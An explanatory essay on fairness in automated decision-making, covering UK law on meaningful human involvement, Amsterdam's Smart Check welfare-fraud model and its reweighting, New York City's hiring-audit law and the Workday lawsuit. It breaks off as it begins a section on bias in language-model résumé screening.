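A recruiter who makes the same mistake as the software might have made it anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) therefore set out to test whether physicians give the AI's wrong diagnosis more often when they can see it. An employer could likewise hide the recommendation for a random sample of applications, then compare the decisions of recruiters alone, the software alone and the two together, separately for female and male applicants. This could reveal a bias that no individual review would show.

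Time per case is easy to record. If an application takes three minutes to read and the typical review lasts 20 seconds, the recruiter cannot be reading most of them in full. A long review is weaker evidence that the recruiter read the application, because it may just have been open on the screen. It is more useful to test whether recruiters catch fewer seeded errors when they have more cases to review.

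Authority is harder to measure, but the employer can count how many overrides managers later reversed and check whether anyone has ever suspended the software. It can also compare how much work it takes to agree with the software and to disagree with it. Green mentions rules that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. Such rules may prevent careless decisions like B's, but they also make it easier to behave like C. Also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements would make the burden more even.

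### "Meaningful human involvement" in UK law

In the UK, the legal protections that apply to a decision now depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved in making it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22A to the UK GDPR, under which a decision is based solely on automated processing if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" (quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon). If such a decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organisation must tell the person affected about it and provide safeguards like those in the EU's GDPR, including a way to contest the result.

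According to the legal news site Mondaq, the Act also allows fully automated decisions in more circumstances than before, except where they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. An employer can automate a rejection and provide the safeguards, or involve a recruiter meaningfully without having to provide them. This gives the employer a reason to describe a recruiter's glance at the screen as meaningful involvement, which is the kind of loophole Green had in mind.

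The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the legal publisher Chambers, it concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, often without realising it. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026). Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common the problem is nationally.

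The ICO expects employers that automate recruitment to test for bias regularly, including through monthly reviews. Employers should also tell applicants how they use automation and how to challenge a decision or ask for a human review. Monthly reviews of results by group could reveal patterns that a recruiter looking at one application cannot see.

The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (March 2026), explains how to tell whether a decision falls under Article 22A. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is due to follow. The statutory test sets no minimum catch rate or review time, so an employer that calls its recruiters' involvement meaningful will have to decide what to measure.

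## Amsterdam's Smart Check: correcting bias by reweighting training data

Amsterdam compared results by group when it tested Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city found that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background too often. It corrected this by changing how much each training example counted, then tried the corrected model on real applicants in the summer of 2023. In that trial, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

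Much of what outsiders know about Smart Check comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. The city gave the newsroom's journalists the model and the code, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. The journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals, as Lighthouse Reports explains in *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

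### What the city built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether investigators should look at the application. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

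Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first decision. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

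Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed to show how each input affects the score. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which staff had labelled as worth investigating or not. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect one group, the model could learn to flag that group too often.

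### The benefit recipients' objections

The city consulted Deloitte and its own data protection officer, among others, and they approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the committee in autumn 2021, and its criticism led them to reduce the number of inputs and exclude age. But in March 2022 the Participation Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

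The 3% figure isn't quite the right comparison, because Smart Check looked for any incorrect application, including honest mistakes. The council's main objection is harder to answer, because a bias test can show that a city spreads suspicion evenly, but not that it should be scoring every applicant for suspicion at all. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed to any version of the system. The city went ahead without the council's support.

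### The first test

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

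The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite biases, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

"Wrongly flagged more often" can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports published percentages for the original model, which are converted into numbers of people below. "Needed investigation" here means that staff judged an investigation necessary.

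| Out of 1,000 applicants in each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Needed investigation and flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Needed investigation but missed | 261 | 243 |
| Did not need it but flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Did not need it and not flagged | 393 | 226 |

Four measures of fairness follow from these numbers.

| Measure | Calculation for Dutch applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
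| Share flagged | 346 of 1,000 applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 137 of the 346 flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 137 of 1,000 applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 137 of the 530 who did not need investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Comparing the shares flagged is also the idea behind the impact ratio in New York City's hiring law. Non-Dutch people fared worse on that measure and on the last two. But Dutch people fared worse on the false discovery rate, because a larger proportion of the flags against them were wrong.

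The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. It thought the false discovery rate measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city only has to check the applications it flags. For a false positive rate, it would also have to find out how many of the unflagged applications were in order.

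However, two groups can have the same false positive share and still be treated unequally. Suppose the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to 13.7%. Only 403 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants did not need investigation, so 34% of that group would still be wrongly flagged, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who did not need investigation.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The measures depend on each other through the base rate, *p*, which is the share of a group that needs investigation. It was about 47% for the Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people needing investigation whom the model flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, so 1 − PPV is the false discovery rate.

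In a group of N people, the model rightly flags N × p × TPR. For every right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the N × (1 − p) people who did not need investigation gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The TPR was 44.4% for Dutch and 59.2% for non-Dutch applicants, which gives

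- Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259, or 25.9%
- Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439, or 43.9%

These match the published rates. If the model had the same PPV and TPR for both groups, the last two terms would also match across groups, but the first would still be 0.888 for Dutch applicants and 1.482 for non-Dutch applicants. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants would therefore be 67% more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones.

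Perfect prediction is the exception. If every flag is right, 1 − PPV is zero, and so is the false positive rate in both groups. But a perfect model would still flag 47% of one group and 60% of the other.

Chouldechova (2017) used this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain a dispute about the reoffending score COMPAS. Journalists had shown that its false positive rate was much higher for black defendants than for white defendants. The company behind it replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both claims could be correct because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

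### Does improving one measure always worsen another?

The equation shows that the measures can't all be equal when base rates differ, but it doesn't rule out reducing all the gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the constraint when it compares fairness to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

A much better model, with a PPV and a TPR of 90% for both groups, would have narrowed all four gaps between the groups by making fewer mistakes about everyone. The gap in false positive rates would have fallen from 18 percentage points to 6, the gap in the share flagged from 18 to 13, the gap in false positive shares from 4 to about 1, and the gap in false discovery rates from 6 to zero.

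Higher accuracy isn't always achievable, but other research suggests that the conflict between fairness measures is often milder than it sounds. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) showed, and confirmed on five real datasets, that many possible models nearly satisfy three supposedly incompatible measures at once if people accept small differences instead of demanding exact equality. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) adjusted models' decisions after training and improved three measures together with little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites similar findings from experiments on 18 datasets.

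Bell and colleagues also found that near-equality is easier when an organisation can select only a few people. Suppose Amsterdam investigated just 7% of each group and 60% of its flags were right. With the base rates above, the false positive rates would be 5.3% for Dutch and 6.9% for non-Dutch applicants. The gap is less than two percentage points, but among applicants who should not be flagged, non-Dutch applicants would still be about 30% more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. Whether the result counts as nearly fair therefore depends on whether the rates are compared by their difference or their ratio.

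In Amsterdam there was a real trade-off. When the city narrowed the gap in false positives, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially.

### How reweighting works

Reweighting leaves the training records as they are but changes how much each one counts. The standard formula, which the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders developed, gives each record the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

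The top of the fraction is how often the group and label would occur together if they were unrelated, and the bottom is how often they actually do. In an invented set of 1,000 past investigations, 600 are of people with a Western nationality and 400 are of people with a non-Western one. Staff labelled 500 of the 1,000 cases as worthy of investigation.

| Group and label | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight | Weighted total |
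|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worthy | 240 | 300 | 1.25 | 300 |
| Western, not worthy | 360 | 300 | 0.83 | 300 |
| Non-Western, worthy | 260 | 200 | 0.77 | 200 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 140 | 200 | 1.43 | 200 |

Before weighting, 40% of the Western cases and 65% of the non-Western cases are labelled "worthy". After weighting, the share is 50% in both groups, so inferring an applicant's nationality would not help a model trained on the weighted data predict the label. Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions as those in the table. Nationality was not an input to Smart Check, so the weights could only work indirectly, by changing what the model learned from inputs that correlated with nationality.

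The correction worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) explains where such an improvement comes from. In a simple model that includes group membership, reweighting moves each group's scores towards the overall average. With the invented figures, a Western applicant's score would rise from 0.50 to 0.60, above Smart Check's limit of 0.56, and the applicant would be flagged for investigation. A non-Western applicant's score would fall from 0.65 to 0.50, and that applicant would no longer be flagged. Some of the additional Western applicants will be flagged wrongly.

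The researchers simulated 3,000 datasets for each of several situations, all with correct labels. They had medicine in mind, where a flag brings care and a missed case does harm. When a minority truly had the condition more often, reweighting raised the share of its cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness came from serving this group worse. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. In welfare investigations, being flagged is the harm, so reweighting harms the group with the lower recorded base rate instead.

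### What reweighting cannot correct

The formula is designed to remove any link between group and label, whether the link comes from prejudiced labelling, a real difference, or both.

Reweighting also doesn't correct wrong labels. Suppose caseworkers had no good reason to suspect 30 of the 260 non-Western people in the table. All 260 records now count for less, but the model still learns from those 30 that similar applications need investigating. In experiments reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), biased labels damaged fairness considerably more than having too few people from a group did. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which no correction method removed all historical bias, although the methods did improve fairness in some respects.

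Reweighting protects only the groups included in the weights. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting by nationality made the difference larger. The city later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned before the pilot that the model could treat migrants as a whole fairly and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

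Lighthouse Reports calls such effects on other groups unavoidable, but the city could have tried including parenthood in the weights. Adding characteristics gets difficult, though, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Eight yes-or-no characteristics produce 256 groups, each with two possible labels, so 3,400 training cases would average fewer than seven for each of the 512 combinations.

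Finally, reweighting balances the population in the training data, which may not resemble the people the model is used on. More than half of the training cases were labelled worthy of investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. If only 7% of Dutch applicants needed investigation and the original model kept its error rates, it would flag 27% of all Dutch applicants, and almost nine in ten of those flags would be wrong. This is only an illustration, because the 7% is the share of people caseworkers flagged, not the share who had a problem.

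### The pilot

Before the pilot, the city published an entry titled *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. According to the entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at judging which applications needed investigation. There was evidence for both claims, including an internal test that showed a 20% improvement in accuracy, but that evidence came from past applications. In the entry, the city also promised that one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

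From June to August 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, and both claims failed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and investigators found problems about as often as when caseworkers chose the cases.

The city last changed its register entry in September 2025. It marks Smart Check as out of use but still makes both claims.

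### Why did the bias change direction?

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the limit of 0.56 was too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low limit doesn't explain why the bias reversed.

A lower base rate alone doesn't explain it either. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) proved in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that a model's true and false positive rates stay the same when base rates change, provided that, within each group, both the people who need flagging and those who don't still resemble their counterparts in the old data. The share flagged and the PPV can still change, as can the false positive share, which equals FPR × (1 − p). Suppose reweighting had produced equal false positive shares of 13.7% at the old base rates, with false positive rates of 26% for Dutch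 and 34% for non-Dutch applicants. If both base rates then fell to 7%, the false positive shares would become 24% and 32%, so the original bias would return, not the opposite one.

The correction may have been too strong for the new applicants. If nationality was linked to problem applications in the older data but hardly at all in 2023, the weights would have pushed Dutch applicants' scores up for no reason. Ionescu and colleagues saw something similar with one type of model, which had almost no gap in missed cases until reweighting created one of 4.3 points. But Smart Check had passed its test on applications from 2021 and 2022, so this explanation holds only if something had changed by the following summer.

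Alternatively, the problem may have been in how investigators judged the flagged cases. The pilot's errors fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors had, although a model was now choosing the cases. Both methods would appear biased against women and Dutch people if investigators were more inclined to clear those groups, or if those groups actually made fewer mistakes in their applications. Nobody has published the data needed to test this.

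Chance may also have contributed to the difference between men and women. Suppose the pilot covered 800 of each, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, or women 22% more often. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 1 percentage point in the women's favour to 5 points against them, so the pilot couldn't establish bias by sex. If the shares were 30% and 36.6%, women would still be wrongly flagged 22% more often, but the interval would run from 2 to 11 points against them and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The percentage reported in the news is therefore not enough to judge whether the difference was due to chance.

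Such reversals are common in small samples. *Access Denied* (2025) examined a model that selected one group seven percentage points less often than another. In more than 10% of audits with 1,000 cases, and a quarter of those with 500, the model appeared to favour the group it actually selected less often. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) cites other research in which ordinary sampling variation reversed conclusions about fairness. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) discusses confidence intervals as a remedy and stresses that data become sparse for intersecting groups such as migrant women. Chance could also have made the reweighted model look fairer than it was in its earlier test.

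The data have other limits. Lighthouse Reports had to trust the totals, though it saw nothing to suggest that officials had altered them. When the city repeated parts of its analysis, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report. The totals covered one characteristic at a time, so they can't show whether de Zwart was right about migrant women. Accounts of the pilot also conflict. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications in parallel, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, leaving the city without a direct comparison.

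### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". De Koning said the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it.

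A longer pilot could have given stronger statistical evidence. The city would have needed roughly 6,400 applications to reliably detect a difference between 10% and 12.2%, which would have taken about 12 months at the pilot's pace. But during that time, the model would have continued to expose real people to investigation. The city also had a good reason to stop that was unrelated to the bias, because the model was causing more investigations without finding problems any more often.

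The city then returned to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old system discriminated and said her group had always maintained this. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to deal with the rising cost of living and the burden of documenting every change in a person's circumstances. Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

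### Do such corrections last in use?

Later research gives little reason to think that Amsterdam was just unlucky with its method. *FairSelect* (2026) tested correction methods on simulated and clinical data. Only a minority of single-method runs improved fairness, and some widened the gaps between subgroups. Combinations of methods generally did better. In *Where to Intervene?* (2026), which used artificial data built to protect privacy, reweighting mainly narrowed differences in how many people a model selected. It did little for differences in error rates, which Amsterdam wanted to equalise.

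An organisation can update the correction as its population changes. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) describes a version of reweighting that recalculates the weights with each new case and gives recent cases more influence. But it needs a label for each case, and in welfare a case gets a label only after an investigation. Asiaee and Aryan's method estimates new base rates from unlabelled applications and resets each group's cutoff, but it assumes that people within each group still resemble those in the old data. It also means using different cutoffs for different nationalities, which a city would struggle to defend.

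Most of this evidence comes from simulations or old datasets. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system over five years, notes that independent evaluations of systems in use are still rare.

One of the few is *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026), which studies how Cook County, Illinois, values homes for property tax. The county had long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid too much tax. It introduced a more accurate model in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023, but did not reweight the training data. In Chicago the new model removed about half of the bias, although the estimate is somewhat uncertain. In the suburbs it made no measurable difference.

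The northern suburbs' old valuations were already fairly accurate. In the southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods had nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022. Official valuations stay fixed for the three years between reassessments, so these price rises had already corrected part of the bias. Those prices then stalled in the year the new model was introduced, and its valuations were too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest. An auditor who saw only Chicago would have praised a model that looked useless in the southern suburbs. Liu recommends auditing fairness when the market changes instead of on fixed dates. For a welfare office, that would mean comparing groups again whenever the mix of applicants changes, for instance after new eligibility rules or a rise in unemployment.

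## New York City's hiring law: what a published bias audit shows

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use certain software to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor compare the results by sex and by race or ethnicity every year, and must publish a summary. The law specifies which groups to compare, whereas Amsterdam chose them itself when it tested Smart Check. New York City passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

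### What the law requires

The law covers software that produces a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output, if a computer at least partly worked out which inputs matter and how much. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the output must also be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion the employer reached in another way. If a software score counts for 40% and two other criteria for 30% each, the law applies. If the score and a recruiter's rating count for half each, the law doesn't apply, although the score may still determine who gets an interview.

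The auditor must not work for the employer or the software's provider, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop or use the tool. The employer must post the audit's date, the source of its data, and the number of people and results for each group. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

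### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the software advances 300 of the men (30%) and 210 of the women (21%). The impact ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70.

US employers often compare such figures with the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines adopted in 1978. Under this rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The software in the example would have needed to advance 240 women to reach 0.80. A lower ratio doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that the method is related to the job.

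New York based its calculation on the same guidelines but did not adopt 0.80 as a pass mark. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the software, though it may face a claim under separate discrimination laws.

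A tool can fail one limit and pass another. In the earlier hiring example, the first version of the software had rates of 30% and 24%, which failed the employer's five-point limit but would just satisfy the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.80. A tool that advances 99% of men and 90% of women has a higher ratio, 0.91, but rejects women ten times as often as men.

The ratio also counts all applicants, qualified or not, so unlike the error rates in Amsterdam, it can't show whose applications the software judged wrongly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole decision process. If the software's ranking was biased against women and recruiters made up for it by advancing more of them, an audit of the whole process might not reveal the bias.

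For software that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argued that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, giving a perfect impact ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men, no woman gets an interview.

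### How the data can change the result

The city's rule includes an invented audit of 2,571 applicants that shows how much one selection can change a small group's ratio. The only ratio below 0.80 is the 0.79 for Native American women. The software selected seven of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The auditor could also have left the ratio out, because the rule allows this for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the group's size and selection rate and justifies the omission.

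A small group can also distort the ratios of other groups. In another of the city's examples, three of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, which tied them for the highest rate. If the fourth had also scored above the median, the ratio for white men would have dropped from 0.47 to 0.35 without any change in their own scores.

Pooling data from several employers gives larger groups but may hide what happens at any one employer. The city allows pooling even when the employers hire for different kinds of jobs. Suppose the employer with the 0.70 ratio pools its data with another that had 4,000 male and 4,000 female applicants and advanced 30% of each. The combined ratio is 0.94, and both employers can publish it.

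Pooling data from two employers can also create a gap between men and women that exists at neither. Suppose one employer advances half of all applicants and the other advances a tenth, and each advances women and men at the same rate. If 800 men and 200 women apply to the first, and 200 men and 800 women apply to the second, the pooled rates are 42% for men and 18% for women, a ratio of 0.43. An auditor would have to analyse each employer's data separately to see that the software advanced women and men at the same rate.

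Applicants may decline to give their sex or ethnicity, and the city doesn't let auditors infer it. The audit must report how many people it left out for this reason. The city's hypothetical audit left out 250 people, and the ratio for women among the rest was 0.98. In the most extreme case, where all 250 were women whom the software rejected, the true ratio would be 0.81.

The required calculations cover combinations of sex and ethnicity, such as Black women, which the totals from Amsterdam could not, but they don't cover age or disability. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) drew on audits conducted under the law and identified demographic inclusiveness and data reliability among the problems that need attention. They work for Eticas.ai, an auditing company.

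### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers in the law's first year. They found audit reports from 18, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, quoted the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann, who called the law "absolutely toothless" and blamed the wide discretion it gives employers.

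The figures don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have used it but decided that a recruiter's view counted for at least as much, in which case the law did not apply. Some may have posted an audit that the students missed, and some may have ignored the law. An outsider can't tell these cases apart without knowing which software an employer uses and how much weight the employer gives its output.

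This also makes the published audits a poor guide to hiring software in general. An employer that expects a bad ratio has a reason to conclude that its recruiters, not the software, make the decisions, much as a British employer has a reason to call a recruiter's glance at the screen "meaningful". The published ratios may therefore be better than the unpublished ones.

### What the state's auditors found

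In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. State auditors interviewed officials, tested the complaints system and re-examined 32 companies' published bias audits that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had already checked. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the state auditors found 17 potential violations where the department had found one problem. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and publication.

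These are potential violations, and the 32 companies had at least published something, so the comparison is better evidence about the city's checks than about how many employers comply.

The complaints system did not make up for weak checks. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department, and Timko and Schmidt describe a caller who was told to complain to the employer. The city also asks people for the software's name and type, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of compliance, though the department cited it when testifying to the city council in June 2025. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, the department's head at the time also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources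 for the law.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to research why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found.

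Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a tougher approach under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, but its examples of his earlier work concern consumer protection. The city council also passed a law in 2026 requiring a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement of the hiring law as quiet and mentioned no fines.

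### What a lawsuit can reveal

Workday says that its software "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", and that it tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The first claim could be true even if the software relied on proxies for those traits. An outsider would need to see the tests to judge the second claim, and the applicants' lawyers may be able to get them through *Mobley v. Workday*.

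Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that his résumé could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing staff, which could reproduce past bias. Workday disputes this and denies wrongdoing.

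The court has not decided whether the software discriminates. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but allowed claims of disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms one group. In June 2026 she also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent affected applicants as a class. Workday opposed this in November and asked the court to break up the existing group of applicants with age claims. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued.

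Before trial, each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other, a process called discovery. The plaintiffs can ask what data Workday used for training, what its internal tests found, and which settings each employer chose, none of which is included in a published ratio. One of the disputed features, Fetch, brings past applicants to recruiters' attention. New York's law might not cover Fetch, because the law excludes searches for people who haven't applied for the job being filled.

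According to Bot Mutiny's report on Workday's November filings, 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' statements had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. Workday argues that applicants got the same rejection or silence from both groups. That proves little, because most applications end this way. According to a Workday witness, employers using its recruiting system made about one offer for every 13 applications in 2024. It would be more useful to know whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, at the 112 employers than at the others.

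However, Workday says that the data from discovery contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on what caused the rejections. Missing data may therefore weaken the lawsuit, as they do a city audit. The case could also end without a finding on whether the software is biased. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that Workday argued in January that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. A settlement might also keep the evidence confidential.

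### Is a narrow number better than none?

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, called the law a "landmark framework" but asked the city to define an adequate audit, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools Updated*. Defenders can point out that a ratio is evidence about outcomes, calculated by an outsider using a formula the employer didn't choose. Neither Workday's certificate nor AstraZeneca's internal audit gave the public anything similar. The notice to applicants may matter as much as the ratio. Claims Journal reports that few lawsuits have been filed over hiring software, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing that employers use it.

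A critic of the city's first draft argued that fairness "cannot be boiled down to a simple impact ratio" and that the audits would probably be misleading (the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*). The critic wanted auditors to consider whether the scores measure what they should, known as validity, as well. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 can truthfully say that an independent auditor checked its software for bias, and applicants may assume that the check covered age, disability and accuracy. The objection is persuasive, but it is a stronger reason to stop calling the check an "audit" than to stop publishing the ratio. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes that employers could also check individual decisions for bias and have a person review those the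 check flags.

Illinois and Connecticut have different rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Connecticut will require notices, but not audits, starting in October 2027, and its courts may consider an employer's bias testing when judging discrimination claims. This gives employers a reason to test more than the minimum, since an opposing lawyer may examine the results, but applicants might never see them unless someone sues.

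## Language models screening résumés: written reasons and hidden bias

An employer can test its screening software for bias beyond what New York City's audits require by giving it the same résumé twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. Economists have long used this method to test human recruiters. It also suits large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they can process thousands of résumés cheaply. The models can also write a reason for each recommendation, which an employer might present as proof that its hiring is explainable and fair.

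Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether the reasons language models write for their screening decisions reveal bias. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and changed only the names and pronouns to present each candidate as Black or White and female or male. Each model decided whether to interview the candidate, and the researchers compared interview rates between the matched versions.

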